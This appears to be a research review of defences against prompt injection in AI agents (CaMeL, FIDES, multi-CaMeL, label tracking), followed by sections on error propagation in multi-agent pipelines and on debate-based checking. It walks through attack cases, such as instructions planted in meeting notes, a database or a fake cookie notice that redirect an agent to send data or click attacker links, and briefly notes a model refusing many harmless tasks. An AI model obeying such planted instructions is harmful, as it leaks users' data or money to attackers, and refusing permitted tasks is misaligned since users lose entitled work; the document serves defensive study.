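CaMeL builds on Willison's (2023) proposal, in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, to split an assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them.

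If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model issues a command to fetch it, and the controller stores the text under a name such as `$VAR1`. The privileged model's next command is to summarize `$VAR1`. The quarantined model writes the summary, the controller stores it as `$VAR2`, and the privileged model issues a command to display `$VAR2`. The privileged model receives only the names, so an instruction hidden in the email never reaches it. Willison allowed one exception, for output that ordinary code can verify, such as a choice from a fixed set of categories.

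He called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model undoes the protection.

Debenedetti and colleagues found a further weakness in Willison's design. Willison (2025) accepted it as a flaw in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are both in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the notes, extract the two details, fetch the document and send it. But someone who can edit the notes can plant an instruction that makes the quarantined model return a different address. The assistant then follows the same plan but sends the document to the attacker.

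### How CaMeL handles a request

CaMeL keeps the two models and replaces the controller with an interpreter that tracks data:

1. The privileged model writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It works from the user's request and the tool descriptions, before the agent has read anything else.
2. The interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. When a step needs a detail from untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which returns a value in a format the program specifies, such as an email address.
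3. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and its permitted readers. A value derived from other values takes on their labels too.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a short Python function that examines the arguments and their labels and either allows or denies the call.

In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) give the example of a policy that allows a bank password to be changed only if the new password came from a trusted source. They also explain that different parts of one result can need different labels. For example, the description of a calendar event may be trustworthy if the user wrote it, but not if a guest did.

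As with any schema, the format in the second step can't ensure that the address is Bob's.

### Bob's document, line by line

A simplified program for Bob's document might look like this:

```python
notes = find_meeting_notes()
doc_name = quarantined_model("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
address = quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_from_drive(doc_name)
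send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

When the interpreter combines values, it keeps all their sources but only the readers they have in common. If the user, Bob and Carol may read the notes, and the user, Bob and Dan may read the document, then only the user and Bob may read a value that combines the two.

| Value or call | Sources | Permitted readers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
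| `notes` | Notes file | User, Bob, Carol | Allow, because reading the file sends nothing out |
| `doc_name` | Notes file, quarantined model | User, Bob, Carol | Allow, because the quarantined model can't act |
| `address` | Notes file, quarantined model | User, Bob, Carol | Allow, for the same reason |
| `document` | Drive, notes file, quarantined model | User, Bob | Allow, because fetching the file sends nothing out |
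| `send_email` | Those of `address` and `document` | User, Bob | Depends on the policy |

One policy requires the recipient's address to come from a trusted source. The interpreter would then stop at the last line and ask the user, regardless of whether the address was Bob's or the attacker's. Another policy requires the recipient to be a permitted reader of the email's contents. This policy allows Bob's real address without asking the user and blocks the attacker's.

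The second policy is more convenient, but it doesn't protect the document's name. If the planted instruction makes the quarantined model return the name of a different file that Bob is allowed to read, Bob receives the wrong file.

For refunds, the shop could write a policy that accepts an account number only if it came from the record of the original payment. A number from the customer's email would then fail at the payment call, even though every field in the request was valid.

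### Results on AgentDojo

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office, a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel service. It also has about 35 goals for an attacker, such as sending a payment to the attacker's account. The benchmark plants instructions for these goals in the data the agent's tools return. A program then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

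CaMeL's original evaluation recorded two successful attacks, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains both. In one, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, and the benchmark wrongly counted this as obeying the attacker. In the other, the user had told the agent to make a payment according to a document that the attacker controlled. CaMeL's stated guarantees don't cover attacks of that kind.

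Other researchers have since tested CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with the model MiMo-v2.5 when CaMeL's policies were off, and that CaMeL blocked every attack when they were on. Separating the two models was therefore far from enough without the policies, as the example of Bob's address would suggest.

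It is less clear how much CaMeL reduces task completion. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance as comparable, and Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite a completion rate of 67%. The reruns are less favourable. In the *SecureClaw* rerun, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the SecureClaw system completed 59 with slightly weaker security. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, and it completed 49 tasks. They also tested their own extension of CaMeL. Under both systems, the programs for 22 tasks failed to do what the user wanted, and another 17 tasks were blocked for breaking a policy. Better planning could fix many of the failures, but completing the blocked tasks would require different policies or a person's approval.

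Stronger models lose less task completion under CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and ran CaMeL in each, with its policies off. Completion fell from 78.4% to 38.1% with GPT-4.1, but only from 86.6% to 73.2% with GPT-5.5. With Claude Fable 5 it fell from 91.1% to 84.4%, excluding the many harmless tasks the model refused.

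CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent on the median task. Some designs need less computation. *Kairos* (2026) applies policies without calling a model and escalates only the cases the policies can't decide. This added 17.7% to token use on ordinary runs and 33.6% under attack.

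Models now resist AgentDojo's attacks too easily for the benchmark to show much about new defences. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), every model tested resisted all 105 attacks even with no policies in force. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test. They caution that this doesn't make the model immune, because attackers who adapted their methods succeeded against every frontier model in a large public competition. The better argument for CaMeL is that its protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

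### FIDES: planning one step at a time

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which uses similar labels but doesn't write the whole program in advance. The planner chooses one tool call, receives the result and then chooses the next. If part of a result is less trusted than what the planner has read so far, FIDES hides that part in a variable.

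The planner may open the variable, but everything in its context then counts as untrusted. FIDES blocks any later action that its policies reserve for trusted contexts. This is close to the rule David C relayed, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading.

Costa and colleagues also describe a way to give the planner a little information about a variable without showing it the contents. Suppose the user asks the agent to read three emails and add a meeting to the calendar if one of them requests it. The planner calls a quarantined model to check for such a request, and constrained decoding limits the answer to true or false. One bit can hardly carry an instruction, so a policy may let the planner act on it. A hostile email could still cause an unwanted meeting, but it couldn't use that answer to order a payment.

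The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, without this last feature. Not counting cases that the benchmark had misjudged, an ordinary agent carried out 152 attacks. FIDES carried out 21 with its policies off and none with them on. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
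| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding untrusted data let the system complete some of the tasks that the policies had blocked. The exception was travel, where the policies already allowed most actions and GPT-4o struggled to use the variables. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, raised the travel figure to 68%.

The perfect security result was partly due to the labelling. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. A company labelling its own data doesn't know which fields future attacks will use, and attackers will look for a field the company wrongly marked as trusted.

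### Labels that spread too far

Both systems treat combined data conservatively. If a model reads ten documents and one is untrusted, its answer counts as untrusted, even if that document didn't affect the answer. Everything derived from the answer then gets the same label, a problem known as label creep. *SPA* (2026), a related design for agents that keep data between requests, rejects a call if even one argument is insufficiently trusted.

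Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how labels spread in groups of agents that never removed them. Labels spread least when agents could communicate directly. They spread further when messages had to pass through intermediaries, which picked up the labels of everything they relayed. Keeping sensitive tools with a few agents also helped. But no arrangement prevented the spread, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems need a controlled way to remove labels.

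Developers can label individual tool-call arguments and write a rule for each. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested such rules on an ordinary GPT-4o agent. The agent completed 62.5% of AgentDojo's tasks under these rules and 33.2% under FIDES's policy. Attacks succeeded at similar rates, 0.9% with the per-argument rules and 0.6% with FIDES's. The test didn't include FIDES's planner, which hides untrusted data to avoid this drop in completed tasks.

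Another approach is to estimate which inputs influenced a call and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) does this, and none of 34 attack calls got past a policy like FIDES's. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even with a true miss rate of 8%, there would be no misses in 34 calls about one time in 17. This approach also makes security depend on a statistical estimate, which CaMeL and FIDES were designed to avoid.

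### Who writes the policies

CaMeL needs no change to the model or to the services it calls, so the application's developer can add it without anyone else's cooperation. But somebody has to label the output of every tool and write a policy for every tool that can do harm. The CaMeL paper lists this as a limitation, and Willison writes that he is nervous about anything that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

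Tallam and Miller, who work at a security company, expect large organisations with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They recommend keeping shared rules in a central system and sorting actions into three levels of risk. Reading open data would need only a basic check, changing the user's own files might need a quick confirmation, and sending money or email would need the full check and the user's approval. They don't test this proposal on AgentDojo.

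Nikolaou and colleagues' extension could make some policies easier to test. It checks the privileged model's program before running it, and covered 22 of the 28 security policies they took from CaMeL's evaluation. The rest depend on facts that the program doesn't contain, such as who can currently read a file. The extension can also enforce rules about the order of calls, such as requiring a security agent to get approval before it cuts a computer off from the network. CaMeL's policies can't naturally express these rules because each check covers one call at a time. If a program breaks a rule, the model receives an explanation and can rewrite the program before the agent has done anything.

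### Confirmations that nobody reads

When a policy blocks a call, the agent can ask the user for permission. Willison warned in 2023 that people who receive too many such requests learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. They could then approve an attacker's request just as quickly.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, reply that labels can reduce requests for approval. Many agents ask before every important action because they can't tell which ones are safe. An agent with labels needs to ask only when a call breaks a policy. Kolluri and colleagues also argue that the usual comparison is unfair to systems such as CaMeL, because it gives the protected agent no human help while letting the unprotected one act as if a person had approved everything.

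On AgentDojo, basic label tracking cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. The paper's own agent, Prudentia, which builds on FIDES and tells the planner about the policies, cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But the user might endorse the email without noticing a hidden eleventh item, which separate approvals would have shown by itself. The experiments counted requests and assumed that people would approve them, so they don't show whether people read one request more carefully than ten.

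### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

CaMeL's privileged model has to write its program without access to the data. This works for Bob's document, but not for a request to do whatever is on today's to-do list, because the steps depend on what is on the list. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures on ordinary tasks came from committing to a plan too early. Costa and colleagues classified about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks as depending on data in this way, compared with 5% of the office tasks.

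*The LLMbda Calculus* describes a task in which the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With CaMeL's policies off, the privileged model wrote a program that could call any of its tools, depending on what the file said. Whoever wrote the file could therefore choose the agent's actions, and two attacks succeeded this way.

The problem is greater for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches in advance for the screens it might encounter. Programs grew to 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo. The best commercial models kept up to 57% of their usual performance.

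An attacker can't add a step to such a program but can influence which branch it takes. In one of Foerster and colleagues' attacks, an advertisement looked like a cookie notice. The program already had a branch for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. A policy can't easily prevent this, because a click at a given position might close a notice, delete a file or open a website.

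Some agents also have good reasons to follow outside instructions, such as those in a software library's documentation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that verifying its signature could justify a less restrictive label. The policy would still have to limit what the agent may do with the documentation.

### Labels lost between agents

The protection can also fail when one agent hands data to another, even if every agent runs CaMeL correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a three-agent system and asked it to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants. One agent read the applicants' details from a database, a second coordinated the work, and a third could send Slack messages and emails. The database contained a planted instruction to email the details to an outside address.

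The first two agents followed their programs and ignored the instruction. The coordinating agent then asked the third agent to send the summary to Julie, and included the summary in its message. The third agent treated the whole message as its user's request. Its privileged model read the planted instruction and wrote a program that sent the Slack message and also emailed the data to the attacker.

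Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that their example generalizes. If one agent can call another and any tool returns untrusted data, some request will let that data change an agent's program. The proof assumes only that users can ask the agents to use their tools in ordinary ways.

The fix, multi-CaMeL, is a typed interface that gives each handoff two fields. One holds the instruction, and the interpreter blocks anything derived from a tool's output from entering it. The other holds data, which keeps its provenance labels and stays hidden from the receiving agent's privileged model. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Task completion fell further with GPT-5.5, from 73.2% to 66.0%, and stayed at 84.4% with Fable 5.

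Labels can also go missing inside a single agent. Suppose a program selects account A for a payment if an email contains the word "urgent" and account B otherwise, and the user supplied both account numbers. The email determines which account gets the money, but CaMeL's interpreter can miss this dependency and leave the selected account number labelled as trusted. Multi-CaMeL has the same gap. FIDES's formal guarantee also excludes such indirect influence, because Costa and colleagues considered a stricter guarantee too restrictive to be practical.

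### False values from permitted sources

Labels record where a value came from, so a false value passes if its source is permitted. If a clerk typed the wrong account into the shop's payment records, or an attacker got into the records and changed the account, the refund policy would accept it. To catch either problem, the shop would have to compare the account with separate evidence, such as the card company's record of the original payment.

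Text that the agent only displays can cause trouble too. Costa and colleagues point out that an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary, which FIDES would deliver because the plan called for a summary. Tallam and Miller describe a document containing an instruction to forward a file to an outside address. If the agent repeats that instruction in its summary, an employee may follow it, and CaMeL's policies don't apply to the employee's actions.

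## A four-agent financial pipeline: checking facts early or late

Catching a false figure from a permitted source requires checking it against the facts, which can be done at several points in a long pipeline. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, compared checking at every handoff with checking once at the end, and concluded that "when you verify matters more than whether you verify". Their experiment gives good reasons to check early, but it doesn't support a conclusion that strong, mainly because their end check couldn't change the report.

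### From a number in a filing to a sentence in a report

The pipeline uses four models in sequence to answer questions about American companies' filings with the securities regulator. A researcher copies figures from the filing, and an analyst uses those notes to calculate ratios and yearly changes. A writer turns the analysis into a report of 300 to 500 words, which a reviewer checks for internal consistency. Each later model receives only the previous model's text, so the reviewer does not have the filing.

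The questions came from FinanceBench, a public set of 150 questions with expert answers. Singh and Pawar used the 140 that produced figures they could alter. After the researcher model finished its notes on each question, a program changed two or three figures in them, for a total of 346. It raised or lowered dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. The other three models then worked from the altered notes.

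Singh and Pawar illustrate the effect with Boeing. Suppose the company's cost of goods sold was $63.1 billion, but the notes give $71.2 billion. The analyst compares the figure in the notes with the previous year's and reports a rise of 8.3%. The writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the report because it is internally consistent. But a rise of 8.3% to $71.2 billion implies that the previous year's cost was about $65.7 billion, so the true cost had fallen by 4%.

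The error also becomes harder to check as it moves through the pipeline. Anyone with the filing can look up $71.2 billion in one step. Checking the 8.3% takes two figures and a formula. To check the sentence about supply chains, a reader first has to work out which figures the writer relied on.

### Fewer errors found at each stage

In their first experiment, Singh and Pawar used GPT-4o-mini for all four jobs and ran two checkers on the text from each stage. One was a larger model, GPT-4o, which audited the text without any sources. The other was a program that compared numbers in the text with the expert answers, the supporting passages and the researcher's notes from before the errors were added.

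| Text checked | Errors found by model judge | By number matcher | By either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's notes | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's figures | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's report | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewed report | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Most of the decline in detection came at the first two handoffs. The reviewer changed little, so detection stayed nearly the same after that. In the final text, both checkers missed 82 of the 346 errors, or 23.7%.

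Singh and Pawar argue that the pipeline destroys the information a checker would need. The number matcher still found two-thirds of the errors in the final text, which suggests that this is only partly true. A wrong number often stays in the report, as $71.2 billion does in the Boeing example. Some of the misses may be harmless because the writer had left the wrong figure out. In a later experiment, about a third of the planted figures had disappeared by the writer's stage without any check.

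Singh and Pawar then tried other judges on the researcher's notes, where errors are easiest to find. Llama 3 70B found 51.4% of the errors and Qwen3.5-397B found 87.0%. The judges did better on percentages than on dollar amounts, because a cost that is 20% too high can still look normal for a large company. Singh and Pawar estimate that the best judge would find 60% to 65% of the errors in a final report, but they didn't measure this.

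Several of the models were old by 2026, including GPT-4o and the GPT-4o-mini that ran the pipeline. The judges' performance varied widely, which suggests that newer models could do considerably better. But a judge without sources can't detect that a plausible figure is wrong unless it has memorized the right one.

### One check at the end or one at every handoff

The main experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash for all four jobs. Singh and Pawar ran the pipeline with no check, with one check after the reviewer, and with a check, which they call a gate, at each of the three handoffs. All the checks were ordinary code that compared numbers with reference values and allowed differences of up to 2%. When a gate found a wrong number, it added a note with a corrected figure for the next model to use.

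| Result | No check | End check | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Planted errors corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Rated quality, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gates produced far more accurate reports, but these were rated lower in quality than reports from the end check. The rating measured internal consistency without reference to the right answers, so a fluent report built on a false figure could score well. Singh and Pawar found only one false alarm among 266 interventions. They blame the lower rating on 87 cases in which the wrong figure disappeared but the next model didn't supply the right one, leaving a gap in the report. They expect that putting the right figure directly into the next model's input would fix most of these.

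Part of the difference in quality is probably chance. Reports checked at the end scored 0.28 points higher than unchecked reports, even though the end check ran after the report was finished and couldn't change it. The gated reports scored 0.23 points lower than the unchecked ones, which is a smaller difference.

### Why the gates' catch rates don't multiply

The gate after the researcher caught 75.4% of the errors, the gate after the analyst 51.7% and the gate after the writer 10.7%. Singh and Pawar take this as a measure of how quickly errors become impossible to catch. But they calculated every rate as a share of all 346 errors, and many of those errors were no longer in the text when the later gates ran. Dividing each rate by the share of errors still present at that gate gives a less steep decline.

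| Gate after | Caught, of all errors | Errors still in the text | Caught, of those still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 75.4% | 96.8% | 78% |
| Analyst | 51.7% | 70.2% | 74% |
| Writer | 10.7% | 24.6% | 43% |

Singh and Pawar also multiply the three miss rates to predict how many errors will survive:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106, or 10.6%

They measured 16.2% and attribute the difference to numbers that changed format, for example through rounding. A larger problem is that the formula treats 48.3% as the second gate's miss rate on errors that the first gate missed. The first gate caught 261 errors, and all three together caught 266 (76.9%). The later gates found only 5 of the 85 errors that the first had missed, whereas the formula implies about 48. The remaining 80 errors (23.1%) got past every gate. Survival was below 23.1% because some of the uncaught figures never reached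 the final report.

The gates shared blind spots, probably because they used the same matching method. If the matcher can't match "71200" in a table of millions to $71.2 billion, it will probably fail the same way at the next handoff.

Nearly all of the second gate's catches must have been errors that the first gate had already flagged. The analyst's text still contained 70.2% of the planted figures, even though the first gate had flagged 75.4% of them. The analyst either ignored many of the notes or repeated the wrong figures alongside the corrections. The share fell to 24.6% in the writer's text, so a second warning may have helped. Singh and Pawar advise developers to start with the first gate and say that the last gate is hard to justify when resources are limited. But they didn't run the pipeline with the first gate alone, so their results can't show how much the repeated warnings contributed.

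The advice also depends on where the errors began. Singh and Pawar planted every error in the researcher's notes, immediately before the first gate. That gate could not have caught an error the analyst made later, such as dividing the wrong pair of numbers.

### An end check that could not correct anything

The comparison varies both the timing of the check and what happens after it finds an error, although Singh and Pawar say it isolates timing. A gate could get the next model to correct a figure, but the end check could only record that the figure was wrong. The end check's survival rate could therefore hardly improve, however many errors it found, and the 2.3-point difference from having no check must be chance.

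A fairer end check would remove the errors it found or send the report back. Its effect can be roughly estimated from the published figures. In the first experiment, a similar matcher found 67.1% of the errors in the final text. If the end check removed the same share of the 58.4% that survived, about 19% would remain. If it caught only 43%, the share of remaining errors that the last gate caught, about 33% would remain. The lower catch rate is probably too pessimistic, because most of the errors that reached that gate had already passed two others.

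Both estimates combine results from different runs, and the first also combines results from different models. They suggest that an end check able to correct errors would have closed well over half of the 42-point gap. Checking at every handoff might still have done better, but by much less than the published comparison suggests.

### Right answers that a working pipeline lacks

The gates also compared each number with a known right answer. Few real pipelines have this advantage, because a company that already had the right answers would have little need for a researcher model.

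A working pipeline does have the filing. *AgentFixer* (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that compares a stage's output with its input, using text patterns and approximate matching, and doesn't need the right answer. If it compared the researcher's notes with the filing, a check like this should flag $71.2 billion if the figure appears nowhere in the filing, but it would miss a real figure copied from the wrong year. One handoff later, it would also miss the planted error, because the analyst has used the number it received. A check between neighbouring stages can catch an error only where the error enters, so every stage that might introduce one needs its own check.

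A narrower argument for early checking still holds despite these objections. Comparing a raw number with its source is precise and takes little computation. The three gates added about 0.9 seconds in total and made no model calls. Once the number is part of a ratio or a sentence, the same comparison takes more work, and later models may already have built on any error. A final check is still needed, as the end-to-end argument would predict, because the analyst and the writer can make their own mistakes.

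### Sending the sources along with the text

Singh and Pawar didn't test a pipeline that passes its sources to later agents, which they name as a gap in their study. If the reviewer had the filing, it could look up Boeing's costs and correct them. Late checking is hard in their experiment in large part because the agents pass on only text.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, tested a late check that keeps the intermediate outputs and traces claims back through them. It takes one claim from the final text and looks for supporting sentences in the material used for the last step. It then looks for support in the material those sentences were based on, and continues back to the original documents. If it stops finding support, it can often identify the stage where the error probably entered.

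They tested it on summaries of 22 books and on answers drawn from 1,479 news articles. At its strictest setting, it found 86.5% of the unsupported claims in the summaries and 89.8% in the news answers, compared with 69.8% and 57.5% for a check that searched the source documents directly. The strict setting raised many false alarms, and only 44% of its warnings about the book summaries were correct. A more lenient setting increased this to 76% but found fewer unsupported claims. Keeping the intermediate text therefore makes late checking more effective, although the tracing takes many model calls and Singh and Pawar's gates needed none.

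A typed interface could attach a page reference to each figure in the notes. The analyst would pass on the two figures behind each percentage, with their references. A program at the end could then look up both figures and recalculate the 8.3% without interpreting the writer's sentence. This would make the late check nearly as easy as the early one.

Such records also seem to help models pass a claim along without changing it. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, passed claims through five small open-weight models, each summarising the previous one's output. When the models received only text, 31.33% of the claims still had their original meaning at the end. When each claim travelled with its source, evidence and history, 95.73% did. When one model did all five jobs, the share was 62.67% with text alone and 96.95% with records.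 The models with records also had to return the claim in a separate field, which may account for part of the improvement. Nothing in the system verified the claims, so it would preserve the wrong figure of $71.2 billion as faithfully as the true one, but a later checker would still have the original claim to examine.

A pipeline can also pass on a judgement about a claim's sources along with the claim. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) presents 100 cases in which several web pages repeat a claim that came from one weak source. When asked directly, GPT-4o recognised the weakness in 97 of them. When it passed only a written summary to the next step, 76 of the 100 answers presented the claim as established. When it also passed on its own label for the sources, 3 did. The models followed wrong labels almost as readily. In runs with a less reliable labeller, they accepted the claim in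 159 of the 164 cases where the label wrongly called the sources independent.

Having the sources doesn't guarantee that a model will use them well. Jiao and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the pages and a list of which page cited which, and it still presented 22 of 30 weak claims as established. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made this mistake in none of the 100 cases, even though they were given only the pages.

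Errors don't always grow along a chain, either. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) gave each model the original question and everything the earlier models had written. Over three models, their score for unsupported content fell from 0.422 to 0.272, and factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The questions covered general subjects such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, so later models could correct mistakes from their own knowledge. They would be less able to do that with one company's costs.

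### Whether most failures begin with the plan

Singh and Pawar planted errors at points they chose, whereas *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) recorded where errors arose on their own. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor worked on the question after seeing that answer, and a critic could revise the result. Barrak tried eight arrangements of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 questions from three benchmarks. The table shows how often each model's answer was wrong as planner.

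| Planner | AGIEval (exam questions) | PythonIO (programming) | LogiQA (logic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.35% | 0.79% | 15.19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.43% | 3.94% | 22.03% |
| GPT-4o | 40.49% | 11.02% | 28.62% |

Barrak reports that the vast majority of the pipeline's unrecovered failures began with the planner. The rule for assigning blame makes this result likely. It attributes a failure to the critic if the critic spoiled a right answer from the executor, to the executor if the executor spoiled a right answer from the planner, and to the planner if all three models were wrong. A question that was too hard for any of them therefore counts as a planning failure, even if a better first answer would have made no difference. The "plan" was also a complete answer, so the result is weak evidence about plans in the ordinary sense.

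Later stages corrected many of the planners' errors. GPT-4o gave 213 wrong first answers on AGIEval across two arrangements, but those pipelines ended with 84 wrong answers, so later stages must have corrected at least 129 of the 213, or 61%. These stages had an advantage over Singh and Pawar's analyst and writer because they received the original question as well as the previous answer.

The models differed in how safely they corrected answers. As executor, Claude corrected a wrong answer on about 10% of questions and spoiled a right one on 0.25%. As critic, it corrected 3.04% and spoiled 1.90%, so the spoiled answers offset more than half of its corrections.

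Barrak also compared a simple pipeline with one that used a structured handoff and kept a record of each stage. With Claude in all three roles, the structured version raised accuracy on PythonIO from 61.42% to 97.64%. It made little difference on LogiQA, and a few arrangements became slightly worse. The best structured pipelines beat Gemini alone by at most a little more than a point. On questions this short, choosing a better model for the first stage helped about as much as adding two more stages to correct its output.

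### Checking single claims at influential stages

In pipelines that aren't a straight line, the earliest stage isn't always the most important one to check. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, studied how one false claim spreads through groups of agents built with six common frameworks. They put an outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions. In five of the frameworks, every agent had adopted the claim by the end, even in groups that included a reviewer. In the sixth, an average of 89.2% of agents had adopted it.

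In groups where a central agent coordinates the others, how far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In both frameworks of this kind, an error planted in the central agent reached every agent. An error planted in a worker produced infection rates of only 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

Xie and colleagues model the spread much like an infection. If each colleague who repeats a claim has a probability β of passing it on, and k colleagues repeat it, the chance that an agent adopts it in that round is:

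1 − (1 − β)^k

The estimated β is 0.37 for a group in which everyone reads everyone else's messages. At that rate, one colleague would persuade an agent 37% of the time, and four would do so 84% of the time. The estimate is based on a meaningless codeword, so it measures how readily agents copy text, which may differ from how readily they accept a false claim.

Their defence sits between the agents and splits every message into single claims. A small language model compares each claim with those already confirmed. Claims that follow from confirmed ones pass. If a claim contradicts them, the defence returns the message for a rewrite, along with the conflicting evidence. The developer chooses how much to verify the remaining claims. The lightest policy passes them on with a warning, the balanced one fully verifies those from agents that combine, summarise or decide, and the strict one fully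 verifies them all. The table gives averages for three frameworks under attack, where some of the false claims were presented as company policy or an urgent security fix.

| Policy | Uncertain claims fully verified | Final outputs free of the false claim | Usable and free of it | Tokens per safe run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | None | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Balanced | From influential agents | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
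| Strict | All | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

Focusing checks on influential agents worked almost as well as checking everything and used little more than half the tokens. The light policy, which relies on the low-compute comparison with confirmed claims, already provided most of the protection. The defence was weaker in one framework, LangGraph, where 76.7% of final outputs were clean under all three policies when the false claim was presented as a security fix.

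The balanced policy would not automatically protect the researcher, the financial pipeline's most influential stage. It gives priority to agents that combine, summarise or decide, which better describes the writer and reviewer, but every later figure depends on the researcher's notes. A developer would have to identify influential stages by looking at what depends on them, since job titles can be misleading. Full verification also relied on a knowledge base that Xie and colleagues had built themselves, so it had some of the same advantage as Singh and Pawar's gates.

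Xie and colleagues also tested their strict defence without the power to block messages or send them back, which is close to the test that Singh and Pawar's end check needed. The defence still screened and verified claims, and used nearly five times as many tokens as a system with no defence. Only 3.1% of the final outputs were free of the false claim, compared with 2.2% without a defence.

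## Debate and self-correction experiments: a second model as the checker

Singh and Pawar's end check and the weakened version of Xie and colleagues' defence both found errors, but nothing then corrected them. A pipeline with a reviewing model therefore also needs a plan for when the reviewer objects. Suppose the shop's model drafts a £900 refund for a £90 kettle. A reviewer can approve or reject the draft without changing it, or it can rewrite the draft. Rewriting is called self-correction when a model revises its own draft. Alternatively, several models can each write a draft, read the others' drafts and revise their own, which is called multi-agent debate.

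In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) tested debate and self-correction and found that when a model changed an answer, the new answer was usually wrong. Their figures support that finding, but not their further conclusion that more review can't improve accuracy.

### What a changed answer can show

The study used five models, from Llama-3.2-1B to OpenAI's gpt-4.1, and four benchmarks: school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and competition mathematics (AIME). Each model attempted only some of the benchmarks. In the debates, three copies of a model answered separately, then spent four rounds reading each other's answers and revising their own. In self-correction, one copy answered, then reviewed and revised its own answer.

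Nilayam and colleagues count a "detection" whenever the new answer differs from the previous one. This is easy to measure, but it doesn't show that the model noticed a mistake. As they acknowledge, the model may have recalculated from scratch, varied its answer at random or written the same answer differently. For example, their marking program counted a switch from 12π to 37.7 as a change.

Asking a model to reconsider can also change its answer. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to five copies of GPT-4o and studied 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. When each copy reconsidered alone, 37% of the answers changed. This rose to 47% when the copies saw one another's answers, and to 51% when they saw the reasoning too. Much of the apparent persuasion in a debate may therefore be instability in the model's answers.

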